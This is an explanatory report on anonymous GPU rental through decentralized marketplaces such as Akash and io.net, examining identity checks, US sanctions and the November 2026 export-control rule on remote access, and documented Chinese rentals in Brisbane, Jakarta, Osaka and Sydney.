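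AkashChat is a real service of this kind, with models running on Akash. According to its *Privacy Notice* (2025), AkashChat collects account holders' names, email addresses and conversations, as well as payment information if they pay for extra features. Its *Terms of Service* forbid uses such as writing malware and allow the operator to review conversations and suspend accounts. AkashChat can therefore connect a conversation with an account, which a host normally can't, but a name and an email address don't prove the account holder's identity.

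A request can also go through more than one intermediary. When OpenRouter passes a request to AkashML, OpenRouter has the customer's account and AkashML runs the model, possibly on a third party's machine. Each party may know only those it deals with directly. An identity check by the host would mostly identify AkashML, and a check by AkashML might identify only OpenRouter.

Ordinary clouds have the same problem. If the start-up rented its GPU from AWS, AWS usually wouldn't know Maria either. However, AWS makes its customers responsible for what their end users do and requires them to cut off anyone they know is breaking the rules. AWS can enforce that contract against the start-up, although the contract doesn't require the start-up to investigate Maria. An Akash lease imposes no such duty, though a reseller that uses a company's website may have to accept further terms.

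### The argument for privacy

BitLaunch, which sells servers without identity checks, argues that customers shouldn't need a special reason to keep their details private. In *Is No KYC VPS Hosting Legal?*, it rejects the claim that only people doing something illegal want to hide their payment details, calling it a "tiring argument" that people have used against privacy for decades.

A passport scan collected for an identity check can leak, and a customer can't change a date of birth as easily as a password. A journalist working on leaked documents may not want a cloud company's records to show when the work began. Someone running a small model for an evening may reasonably think the risk of handing over a passport outweighs any harm the check would prevent.

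GPUFlow, a GPU marketplace that takes crypto, claims in *How to Rent GPU Without KYC* that identity checks "attach to payment processing, not GPU rental". Banks and card companies require the checks, so ordinary clouds have to carry them out. GPUFlow argues that there is no need to ask for a customer's name if the customer pays in crypto and the blockchain holds the money in escrow.

This argument fairly describes many existing checks. DigitalOcean and Google both use payment details to verify their customers, and io.net requires the most from companies that want to pay later. But the argument covers only some of the reasons to identify a customer. If the law forbids a marketplace to serve certain people, a customer's identity matters even when the payment is secure. BitLaunch and GPUFlow also benefit if the argument is accepted, since they make money from customers who would rather not identify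 themselves.

In 2024, a commenter on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, objected to a US Commerce Department proposal that cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers. The commenter pointed out that a company can't tell who is foreign without checking everyone. Americans would then have to reveal their identity even to host a blog, a chat server or a small social network, so the rule could end anonymous hosting for them too.

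### The argument for checks

The same proposal outlines a case for checks. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in an archive of AI policy, has sections on identifying customers, on foreign resellers and on reporting the training of large AI models. A company that doesn't know who its customers are can't stop someone it has banned from returning with a new email address or wallet, and it has little to give investigators if it discovers misuse later. If nobody has to identify a reseller's customers, anyone who fails a cloud provider's check can go to the reseller instead.

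These reasons are stronger for larger orders. A company that rents hundreds of H100s could do far more harm than a student who rents one gaming card for an evening, yet both could have to hand over the same identity documents. Checking only large orders would spare most small customers, including the blogger in the Hacker News example.

A customer could try to stay under such a threshold by splitting an order among many accounts. This would work well for running many copies of an existing model but badly for training one large model across separate rentals, so a size threshold would be better at catching customers who want to train.

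## What do export controls and sanctions require?

Two bodies of US law, sanctions and export controls, forbid a GPU marketplace to serve some customers, although US law doesn't require it to identify every customer. Sanctions ban deals of any size with named people and companies, and with almost everyone in a few countries. Export controls restrict who can receive advanced chips. Since November 19, 2026, they have also restricted some remote use of those chips by companies headquartered in China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

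An American who rents a gaming card to someone in Iran for an hour has probably broken sanctions law, but a Chinese company that isn't under sanctions can still lawfully rent several hundred H100s.

| | Sanctions | Export controls on advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the Treasury | Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department |
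| Main targets | Named persons and companies they own; most people in Cuba, Iran, North Korea and occupied regions of Ukraine | Companies headquartered in embargoed countries, wherever they operate; buyers in certain countries |
| Minimum size | None | For remote use, more than 12,000,000 TPP, or about 760 H100s |
| Does the seller have to know? | Not for a civil penalty | For remote use, yes |

### Sanctions apply to the smallest lease

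OFAC's rules bind US citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies set up under US law (such as Overclock Labs), and anyone in the US. They may not provide services to a person on OFAC's list, or to a company in which listed persons together own at least half, even if the company itself isn't listed. Other rules ban most services to people in embargoed places. The US lifted most of its sanctions on Syria in mid-2025, though some networks' terms still list it as embargoed. As an exception, OFAC lets companies provide Iranians with many online communication services, including some cloud services, but a GPU for training a model wouldn't obviously qualify.

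A company can owe a civil penalty even if it did not know who its customer was. The maximum is more than $370,000 per violation, or twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. Criminal charges require a willful violation.

OFAC leaves companies to decide how to comply. No sanctions rule requires a GPU marketplace to collect passports, but OFAC has penalized companies for ignoring information they had. In 2020 BitGo, a crypto wallet company, agreed to pay $98,830 over 183 transactions worth about $9,000 in total. It had recorded customers' IP addresses for security but had not used them to block people in embargoed places. The next year BitPay, which processes crypto payments for merchants, agreed to pay $507,375. It had screened the merchants but not the merchants' customers, even though it received information about where those customers were.

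io.net's fraud checks resemble BitGo's security records. If the company is subject to US sanctions law, OFAC would probably expect it to use the same IP addresses to refuse customers in Iran. The BitPay case matters for resellers, because a marketplace that learns where a reseller's users are can't safely check only the reseller. One that never receives this information is harder to blame, which gives companies a reason not to collect it.

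An American renting out one GPU has the same basic duty as a company, and is in principle liable even if they saw only the customer's wallet address. But OFAC considers what the violator knew, the violator's size and the harm done, so it is unlikely to pursue a hobbyist who made an honest mistake. A careful host would check wallet addresses against those OFAC publishes and end a lease if something pointed to a forbidden customer.

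OFAC's rules don't bind foreign hosts in the same way as American ones. But a foreign host can break US law by causing an American company to take part in a forbidden deal, and OFAC can add foreigners who help sanctioned persons to its sanctions list.

Sanctions are harder to apply to software that nobody controls. In November 2024 a US appeals court ruled that OFAC couldn't block certain programs used by Tornado Cash, a service that mixes crypto payments to hide their origin. The court held that these programs weren't property because nobody could own or change them. Akash's protocol is different because token holders can vote to change it. The ruling also didn't exempt the people who use such software, so a US host on Akash is still responsible for its own leases.

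### Renting a chip was not exporting it

The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that export rules didn't cover cloud computing power, and reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that couldn't buy H100s could therefore rent them in another country.

Later rules mostly tightened control over the chips themselves. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a license to send advanced chips to a company headquartered in an embargoed country, even if the chips are going somewhere else. BIS later moved part of this requirement into the AI Diffusion Rule, a broader Biden-era regulation, but announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce that rule. Sellers then asked whether the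 older requirement still applied.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, issued on May 31, 2026, allowed legitimate data centers to keep using the chips they had until further notice. It dealt with who received chips and placed no new limits on who could log in to them.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had already set conditions on remote use in January 2026, but only for a small group of exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how it handles applications to ship certain chips. According to Baker McKenzie, another law firm, BIS used to presume it would refuse licenses for advanced chips bound for China, but now considers applications for H200s and similar chips case by case if they ship from the United States.

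The exporter must certify that nobody on OFAC's list or BIS's Entity List of restricted organizations will get remote access. The buyer must screen its customers rigorously. The application must also list any remote users located or headquartered in eight places, including China, Iran and Russia. A Chinese data center that bought H200s on these terms could hardly offer them on an open marketplace, because it couldn't list in advance customers who might sign up later with only a wallet address.

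### What the November 2026 rule covers

The new rule took effect on November 19, 2026, the day BIS published it. It is an "interim final rule", so it is already binding while BIS takes comments, which are due by January 19. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the government's new term for AI, following an executive order.)

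The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license for some exports of advanced chips to data centers. An exporter needs one if it knows the chips are going to a data center that will provide a significant volume of computing power, directly or indirectly, to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in an embargoed country or Macau. BIS decides applications case by case. The rule exempts systems that recommend products or posts for online stores and social media.

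*Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the restrictions apply to data centers in more than 20 embargoed countries. But the restrictions depend on where the customer has its headquarters, and the data center can be anywhere outside the United States, so one in Norway that serves a Chinese company could need a license.

The BIS rule controls remote use of a chip by controlling the chip itself. BIS hasn't declared that renting a chip is always an export, and Wiley describes the rule as narrowing the old position without fully overturning it. Under US export regulations, a change in how someone uses a chip abroad can count as a "transfer" even if the chip stays where it is. For example, if a data center in Norway buys GPUs for local hospitals and later starts renting a large number of them to a Chinese company, the change counts as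 a transfer, and the data center's owner or operator needs a license.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026), an analysis by a third law firm, adds that this applies even if the current holder of the chips had no part in the original sale. US rules can also cover chips made abroad with American technology, such as the GPUs that Nvidia has manufactured in Taiwan. A covered American chip is still subject to the rule after it is built into a foreign server.

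Data centers that were already serving such customers on this scale have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. BIS warns that those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions". That threat is serious for a data center that regularly needs new chips, but probably less so for a network company that doesn't buy chips. Morrison Foerster considers some of the government's claims about the legality of earlier arrangements "contestable".

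A separate part of the rule requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that someone will divert them. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets reporting requirements. An independent host in São Paulo may therefore find it harder to buy an H100, whoever its customers are. The license requirement also covers transfers within those countries, so buying one secondhand from a local seller may require a license too.

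### How many GPUs make 12,000,000 TPP?

The lawyers at both Morrison Foerster and Wiley give the threshold for a "significant" volume as more than 12,000,000 TPP. TPP stands for total processing performance, the US government's measure of a chip's speed. It is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

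An H100 can do about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Nvidia also advertises twice that speed, assuming the chip can skip many of the zeros, but the TPP calculation doesn't count this. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* roughly confirms the result, equating 790,000,000 TPP with about 50,000 high-end GPUs, or 15,800 each.

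Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,832 gives 757.96, so 758 H100s are just enough to pass the threshold. A B200, which does about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, has a TPP of 36,000, and 334 of them are enough. The other figures in this table also come from Nvidia's published speeds:

| GPU | Sold mainly for | TPP | Covered? | Number needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | Data centers | 36,000 | Yes | 334 |
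| H100 or H200 | Data centers | 15,832 | Yes | 758 |
| A100 | Data centers | 4,992 | Yes | About 2,400 |
| RTX 5090 | Gaming | About 6,700 | Probably | About 1,790 |
| RTX 4090 | Gaming | About 5,285 | Probably | About 2,270 |
| RTX 3090 | Gaming | About 2,270 | Probably not | None |

The entries for gaming cards are an inference. Morrison Foerster lists the existing export categories for advanced chips among the items the rule covers. Under the 2023 definitions, a chip that isn't designed or marketed for data centers falls into those categories only if its TPP is at least 4,800. The RTX 4090 is above that threshold. The RTX 4090 D, a slower version Nvidia made for China, is just below it, and most older gaming cards are well below it.

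The threshold is high compared with the size of these networks. If all 249 GPUs on Akash in June had been H100s and Chinese companies had rented every one, the total would have been 3.9 million TPP, a third of the threshold. io.net's roughly 6,720 active GPUs could exceed it only if many were fast enough and companies from embargoed countries rented a large share. The rule seems intended for much larger deals. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, mentions one rental of about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips, whose combined TPP would be roughly seven times the threshold if they were as fast as B200s.

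TPP measures speed, not total computing. Renting 758 H100s for an afternoon would exceed the 12,000,000 TPP threshold. Renting 700 for a year would stay under it and could deliver 6.1 million GPU-hours, more than twice the roughly 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported using to train its V3 model on a version of the H100 with slower links. A company could therefore train a large model without crossing the threshold if it had enough time and enough GPUs in one place.

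It also matters whether BIS adds together the computing power that different customers rent. BIS's explanation of the rule refers to computing power for "an entity" in one sentence and for "companies" in another. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from the same data center, none comes close to the threshold, but together they pass it. A cautious operator would assume that BIS adds them up. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider separating the machines that serve such customers from the rest.

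### Are hosts on one network "linked"?

The threshold applies to a single data center or to several "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster summarizes as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A digital link is enough, so the facilities don't have to be close together. Morrison Foerster advises the industry to consider sending BIS comments on the threshold and on how the rule combines sites.

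The rule is only a few weeks old, so we can only infer how it applies to a GPU marketplace. Running the same software probably isn't enough to link hosts on Akash. The hosts compete for jobs, each lease is separate, and the network doesn't move work from one host's machine to another's. The blockchain copies its records to many computers, but those records contain prices and leases, not the customers' work.

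io.net has a weaker case, because its software can run one program across machines from several hosts. That looks like sharing resources and balancing workloads. It's less clear that the hosts replicate data as a unified whole, and if the definition requires all three, this could decide the matter. Even if the hosts in one customer's cluster are linked, it doesn't follow that every host on io.net is. Otherwise, a host's legal position would depend on thousands of strangers' machines.

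A customer could also link the GPUs, for example by leasing them from 100 Akash hosts and running software that divides a job among them. Neither the hosts nor the network would have arranged for the machines to work together. Tan warns that companies can hide the size of a training run by spreading it over several data centers. Spreading a job across Akash hosts, however, would mostly suit running separate copies of a model.

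In ordinary English, a gaming PC with an RTX 5090 in someone's bedroom isn't a data center, and connecting a thousand of them doesn't create linked data centers. BIS might disagree if a company managed all the machines as one service, but the wording fits professional hosts much better.

### Who would have the required knowledge?

Under US export regulations, "knowledge" of a fact includes being aware that it is highly probable, as well as being certain of it. The government can infer knowledge when someone deliberately ignores or avoids the facts. A host who sees signs that a customer is part of a Chinese company therefore can't avoid the rule by deciding not to ask.

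For the November rule, the relevant facts are the customer's headquarters or parent company and the amount of computing power it gets. On a decentralized network, different parties may know these things, or nobody may know both:

| Party | Can it tell who the customer is? | Can it tell how much the customer rents? |
|---|---|---|
| Host with eight H100s on Akash | Usually only a wallet address | Can look up other leases by the same address |
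| Overclock Labs, for card customers on Console | Account and payment details | Yes, for that account |
| io.net | Account details, IP address and payments | Yes, across hosts, for that account |
| Anyone reading Akash's blockchain | Only wallet addresses | Yes, unless the customer uses several addresses |

A small host will rarely have the required knowledge. Eight H100s come to about 127,000 TPP, or 1% of the threshold, so the host would have to know about many other rentals and have reason to think all the machines were linked. A customer could also hide the total by splitting its order among 50 wallets.

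A company like io.net is in a better position to know, because it can see one account rent from many hosts, and the account's details might suggest where the customer is based. But it is uncertain whether io.net would need the license, because it doesn't own the chips. The rule places the duty on an overseas data center's owner or operator, "or other party making the transfer". A company whose software chooses the machines and gives the customer access could plausibly be that party, but it could argue that it only introduces customers to hosts.

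A large professional host would find it hardest to claim ignorance. BIS expects data centers to do "robust due diligence", including on who directly or indirectly owns their customers. A data center in Norway with 1,000 H100s can't do that if it leases them all to anonymous wallet holders. The safest course would be to identify large customers outside the protocol, or to limit how much it offers to customers it can't identify. Its chip supplier might also have to ask how it plans to rent out the chips.

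The hardest case is a network that never asks customers where they are based. Prosecutors could call this deliberate avoidance, while the network could reply that it treats everyone the same and has no reason for suspicion. The network's argument seems stronger for a small order, but it weakens as orders grow or warning signs appear. If a customer uses many wallets and deals directly with many hosts, it's possible that nobody will have the knowledge the rule requires. The hosts could then legally provide the computing, even if the customer received far more than 12,000,000 TPP.

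### GPUs inside the United States

The November rule generally doesn't apply to GPUs that stay in the United States. Tan explains that sales to companies operating in the country aren't exports, even when the buyer has a foreign parent, so BIS has few ways to restrict who uses the chips remotely. A host in Oklahoma can usually rent H100s to a Chinese company that isn't under sanctions. However, BIS warned in May 2025 that Americans may need a license if they know their computing services will help train AI for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in an embargoed country.

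In May, before the rule existed, Tan predicted that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese companies to rent from American ones. The November rule has created that incentive. Tan also suspects that Chinese companies have preferred data centers outside the US because the US government can gather intelligence more easily domestically. This concern would deter them less on a marketplace where the host sees only a wallet address.

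The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote access to controlled technology in both American and foreign data centers. The House passed it on January 12, 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* notes that it still needed the Senate's approval and the president's signature. The Senate version has two Republican and two Democratic sponsors, but the bill hadn't become law when Tan wrote in May.

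If the bill passed, BIS would still have to write regulations under its new powers before hosts had to check anyone under it. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, predicts that these regulations would require more identity checks. According to Tan, cloud companies would then have to verify their buyers and the end users, and those that failed to do so could face civil or criminal penalties.

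The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal would have required identity checks on foreign customers regardless of which chips they used. It also included a requirement to report AI training, based on a 2023 executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, before Commerce had issued a final version. The identity checks were based mainly on a 2021 order, which Trump left in place.

That proposal could have affected small hosts more than the November rule does. It covered services of any size that provide processing power and let customers run software of their choice. Its literal wording included even a single American host on Akash, who would have had to identify each foreign customer behind a wallet.

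### Rules outside the United States

In October 2025, the European Union's 19th package of sanctions over the war in Ukraine banned EU companies from providing high-performance computing and certain AI services to the Russian government and to companies established in Russia. The ban applies to the service, so a host can't avoid it by using chips made without American technology.

Under EU sanctions, unlike OFAC's, a host isn't liable if it didn't know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, that it was breaking the rules. Britain moved closer to the American approach in 2022, when its Treasury gained the power to fine people for breaking financial sanctions without proving that they knew or suspected they were doing so.

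Other governments have focused on controlling the chips themselves. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring a permit to export American AI chips or ship them through the country. That makes it harder to smuggle a GPU from Malaysia to China, but it doesn't prevent someone in China from renting one that stays in Malaysia.

Hosts may have to follow the rules of more than one government. A Polish company that rents out a large cluster of H100s has to obey EU sanctions because it is in the EU, and US export controls because it owns H100s. Leasing the cluster to a Russian company could break both sets of rules, while a small lease to an ordinary Chinese company would probably break neither.

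## Have sanctioned or export-restricted users rented from them?

There is no public record of a sanctioned or export-restricted user renting a GPU through Akash, io.net, Render or Aethir. Journalists have documented Chinese companies renting thousands of restricted chips outside China, but those chips were in professional data centers, and lawyers considered the rentals legal at the time. The case closest to the token networks, from 2024, involved a broker, a data center in Australia and payment in crypto.

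### The Brisbane servers

In August 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported on Derek Aw, a former Bitcoin miner who arranged computing power for Chinese companies. He had persuaded investors in Dubai and the United States to pay for servers containing H100s. According to the excerpts in Law in Action's *US-China Locked in Perpetual Cat and Mouse Game*, Aw's company put more than 300 of these servers in a Brisbane data center that June. Three weeks later they were running AI work for a company in Beijing. H100 servers usually hold eight GPUs each, so the Beijing company probably had access to about 2,400 GPUs.

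The platforms that Aw and others used could hide the buyer's identity. The terms were in a smart contract, a program on a blockchain, which identified each party only by a string of letters and numbers. The buyer paid in cryptocurrency. Aw said even he might not know who the buyer was. Chinese companies also often bought through subsidiaries in Singapore or elsewhere.

The article shows that a broker could complete such a deal without learning the buyer's name, but it doesn't show that this happened in Brisbane. Somebody evidently knew the customer was in Beijing. Aw also knew enough about a later customer, for whom he planned a Blackwell cluster, to describe it as a Singapore company with a Chinese parent.

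io.net does appear in the article. Shedlock (2024), in *China Gains Secret Access To Nvdia Microchips By Renting Computers*, quotes a passage about a network of more than 40,000 chips whose user guide advertised that it had no KYC restrictions. The Journal was using io.net as an example of a network without identity checks, not naming it as the platform behind the Brisbane deal.

The Brisbane servers were all in one building, and Aw's investors had bought them to rent out, although the Journal called this business "a decentralized GPU model". The case is therefore better evidence about anonymous payment than about pooling strangers' machines. A broker could use the same kind of contract with any data center willing to accept it.

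Lawyers told the Journal that the buyers, sellers and brokers weren't breaking any laws, because US rules restricted exporting chips, not using them remotely. Quartz's *Nvidia chips are banned in China* notes that Chinese companies had also reportedly rented Nvidia-powered servers from Google and Microsoft. "Legally speaking, they are Singapore companies," Aw said of the customers. That status wouldn't exempt them from the November 2026 rule, which also covers subsidiaries of Chinese companies. The Brisbane servers, at about 38 million TPP, would have been at three times the rule's threshold.

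### INF Tech in Jakarta

The Journal traced a second case in November 2025, this time with an ordinary contract and a named customer. *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, from Tom's Hardware, summarizes its findings. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, an American company that builds AI servers. Aivres sold 32 racks of 72 GPUs each, 2,304 in all, to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million.

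Aivres found a customer to rent the racks, INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care. Indosat bought the racks once INF Tech had signed, and the servers were in place in Jakarta by October 2025.

Lawyers considered this deal legal too. Neither company was on the US Entity List, nor was Fudan University, which reportedly had representatives at the negotiations. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications. Indosat knew who its customer was, and its chief executive, Vikram Sinha, said that American and Chinese customers go through the same regulatory process.

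### Tencent and Datasection

The largest known case involves Datasection, a Japanese company that moved from marketing software into AI data centers. Its stock-exchange filings show the size of the contracts, but the customer's name comes from press reports.

Datasection announced in its *Notice Regarding Receipt of Large-Scale Order* (2025) that "one of the world's largest cloud service providers" would use 5,000 B200s in Osaka under a three-year contract worth $406 million. A second three-year contract, for a data center in Sydney, was worth $800 million. The two contracts total $1.206 billion, which matches the Financial Times' figure of more than $1.2 billion.

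People familiar with the arrangement told the Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, that the customer was Tencent. Asianet News' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China’s Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service* relays a report that also names Tencent, citing one person. Datasection's chief executive, Norihiko Ishihara, would neither confirm nor deny it. Tencent said its use of cloud services is "both transparent and legal", according to MEXC's *Tencent uses Datasection’s Osaka and Sydney data centers* (2025). Tencent didn't deny being the customer in that statement, and the identification is probably right.

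The $1.2 billion figure is out of date. Datasection switched the Sydney contract to the newer B300 and raised its value to $891 million, plus $74 million for setup, according to its *(Change to Disclosure Items) Notice Regarding Large-Scale Order* (2025). The same customer had placed an additional order, which Datasection filled with another company's GPUs. That order averaged $33.2 million a month in early 2026, more than either of the other two contracts.

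Datasection has since withdrawn from the additional order. According to its *Notice Regarding Progress of Previously Disclosed Matter* (2026), the contract ended retroactively from April 1, and Datasection will receive a $35 million fee for arranging the deal. NowNaw, the Tokyo company acting as go-between, will pay the fee, so the customer may still be using those GPUs without Datasection. Datasection cites "various circumstances" for the withdrawal and doesn't mention export rules. The Osaka and Sydney contracts weren't affected.

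The OECD's *Tencent Circumvents US Export Controls to Access Nvidia Blackwell AI Chips* (2025), an entry in an AI incident database, calls the arrangement a loophole but says it didn't violate the rules then in force. Ishihara said the US Commerce Department and Nvidia had approved the use of the GPUs.

These rentals are far larger than anything Akash could supply. The table compares them with the 12,000,000 TPP threshold, which didn't exist when the companies signed these deals:

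| Location | GPUs | Multiple of the 2026 threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Brisbane | About 2,400 H100s | 3 |
| Jakarta | 2,304 Blackwell chips | About 7 |
| Osaka | 5,000 B200s | 15 |
| Sydney (first 10,000 chips) | 10,000 B300s | At least 30 |
| All of Akash, June 2026 | 249 of various types | About a third, if all were H100s |

### Why a large buyer wants one data center

A customer that signs for several years can have a data center built to its needs. The setup fee in Sydney pays for a cluster that only this customer will use and for the design of its network and security. Ishihara said that 5,000 B200s had been enough for AI models less than six months earlier, but that 10,000 "should be the minimum requirement" now. Ishihara sells GPU clusters, so the number may be too high. But even a much smaller training run needs fast links between machines, which separate hosts can't provide over the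 internet.

Moving the training data is another difficulty. *Chinese AI firms ship hard drives abroad to dodge chip curbs* (Huang and Lin, 2025) describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Malaysia with 15 hard drives each. The drives held 80 terabytes of training data, and the engineers' employer had rented about 300 servers at one data center there. Sending 80 terabytes over a 1-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take more than a week. If the company had rented from 50 separate hosts and each needed all the data, it would have had to deliver 4,000 terabytes. It could have given each host only part of the data, but the machines would still have had to exchange updates during training.

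Scattered GPUs aren't obviously cheaper for a buyer of this size either. The Osaka contract brings in $135.3 million a year for 5,000 GPUs, or $3.09 per GPU-hour. An H100 on Akash averaged $2.73 in November 2026, but Osaka's B200s have more than twice the rated speed, so the Osaka price is about half of Akash's for the same rated speed. The comparison is rough because GPU prices rose between the two dates and the customer may pay NowNaw more than Datasection receives.

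A long contract also gives the buyer someone to sue if the machines fail or its data leaks, and it can provide some privacy. Datasection keeps its customer's name out of its filings and deals with that customer through NowNaw, though a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars this way is hiding more from the public than from its supplier. As long as such rentals were legal, a large Chinese company had little reason to look for a host that wouldn't ask its name.

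That changed with the November rule, but the companies first responded by looking for more data centers. Bot Mutiny's *Chinese AI Firms Are Rushing to Rent Nvidia Chips Abroad, Reuters Reports* (2026) summarizes a Reuters story from a week before the rule took effect. Three unnamed people told Reuters that some Chinese companies had contacted data center operators about reserving capacity. One large Chinese cloud provider had discussed doing so, and smaller AI labs were considering similar steps in Southeast Asia.

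Those data centers are becoming harder to rent. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia had set a 51% non-Chinese quota for its overseas cloud partners. *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the rule took effect, some sellers of Nvidia chips went further and told newer GPU clouds they would get no chips if they rented any capacity to Chinese companies.

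The biggest companies have another legal source of compute. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) reports that the two companies had each received about 10,000 H200s that summer. A small lab that can neither buy chips directly nor get a data center contract has more reason to try a decentralized marketplace, but there is no documented example so far.

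### Aethir's marketing and its compliance claims

Aethir has advertised its network as a way around export controls. In a February 2026 post, it wrote that having GPUs in 94 countries allows it to "circumvent GPU export controls" by connecting customers to the nearest available machines. It also promised guaranteed access to high-performance GPUs "regardless of location" and listed "No dependency on a single country or regulator" among the advantages. In the same post, Aethir claimed that it complies with local regulations.

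The explanation doesn't support the claim. If a Chinese company needs a license to use a large cluster in Norway, using a closer one in Malaysia won't remove that requirement.

Aethir's co-founder, Mark Rydon, had sounded much more cautious a year earlier. He said in an interview, *Aethir's Mark Rydon* (Reynolds, 2025), that Aethir didn't accept high-performance computing requests "from places like China" and used geofencing, which blocks connections by location. If "requests" means customer orders, this contradicts the promise of access regardless of location. But Rydon then explained that H100s aren't supposed to be in China and that Aethir doesn't allow "that compute to onboard", which sounds like a rule for hosts. Aethir's published rules do bar GPUs located in China.

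Rydon also argued that a network needs KYC checks and service agreements if it wants "$100 million deals". This is plausible, since a customer spending that much will want a contract with a company it can identify. The argument is less reassuring about small customers, and Rydon didn't explain at what size the checks begin.

None of this is evidence that an export-restricted customer has used Aethir. When Aethir published the post, most remote rentals by Chinese companies were still legal, so it could have meant "circumvent" literally without describing a crime. But if Aethir supplied a restricted customer and then argued that it had no reason to suspect anything, prosecutors could cite the post to show that it had advertised to customers who wanted to avoid export controls.

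### North Korea, Iran, Russia and criminals

No published enforcement action, court case or threat report appears to identify a GPU customer tied to North Korea, Iran or Russia on any of the four networks, and the networks do not appear to have announced finding one. There also appear to be no published cases of criminals renting GPUs from them. The people who attacked io.net in 2024 posed as hosts rather than customers.

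The known export-control cases mostly involve physical chips. TechRepublic's *Banned Nvidia AI Chips Keep Reaching China Despite US Crackdown* (2026) describes US cases in which brokers allegedly used front companies and intermediaries in other countries to send restricted technology to China and Russia. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced Nvidia chips reaching China through university purchases and shipments via Southeast Asia. These cases show that restricted buyers work hard to get chips, but buyers who own smuggled GPUs don't need to rent them.

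In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model that scored nearly as high as the latest American ones. Stanciuc (2026), in *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*, reports that a senior White House official then accused Moonshot of obtaining Nvidia's best hardware illegally and of accessing the same chips remotely through someone in Thailand. The accusation isn't a finding, and the official didn't name the other party or coordinate the statement with the Commerce Department. Nothing in the accusation indicates that Moonshot used a token network.

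A few days later, BIS's enforcement staff began listing the countries where Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely. They made a separate list of countries with black markets that send chips into China. Stanciuc found the first list unusual because the conduct it covered was still legal.

### What the lack of cases can show

The lack of enforcement cases is very weak evidence that Chinese companies haven't rented from these marketplaces. Before the November rule, it would generally not have been an offense for a Chinese company that wasn't under sanctions to rent GPUs abroad through io.net. The rule is too recent to have produced cases.

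Renting to a sanctioned user was illegal throughout, but a case can begin only if someone recognizes the customer. Suppose each such rental has a chance d of becoming public. If there have been n rentals, and each comes to light or stays hidden independently of the others, the chance that the public has heard of none is (1 − d)ⁿ:

| Number of rentals | Chance of no public case if d is 1% | Chance of no public case if d is 0.1% |
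|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 100 | 37% | 90% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 61% |

Nobody knows d, the chance that a given rental would be discovered. At 1%, the lack of known cases would be good evidence against hundreds of rentals but would tell us little about whether there were ten. At 0.1%, even 500 could easily have gone unnoticed. Rentals also aren't independent. If a few customers accounted for most of them, investigators would have fewer people to find, and the lack of cases would be weaker evidence.

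Large rentals are harder to hide. The INF Tech deal involved a server maker, a telecommunications company and a university, and journalists found people willing to discuss it. Datasection had to tell its shareholders about its contracts. The networks' limited capacity is even stronger evidence against such rentals. In June 2026, Akash had only 249 GPUs of any kind, so it couldn't have supplied INF Tech's 2,304. io.net had enough GPUs in total, but many were gaming cards or belonged to separate hosts.

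The only record of who rented one H100 for a weekend may be a wallet address. Searching Akash's public leases for addresses on the US sanctions list probably wouldn't identify sanctioned renters, because most of the listed addresses are for Bitcoin, Ethereum and other large blockchains.

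## How serious is the unmonitored access, and what could reduce it?

The danger depends mostly on how many GPUs a task needs. Akash makes it easy to rent GPUs anonymously, though it is far too small to train a leading AI model. But a handful of GPUs can run a capable open model with its safeguards removed, and almost nobody supervises rentals of that size, on these networks or on ordinary clouds.

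### Could someone train a leading model on Akash?

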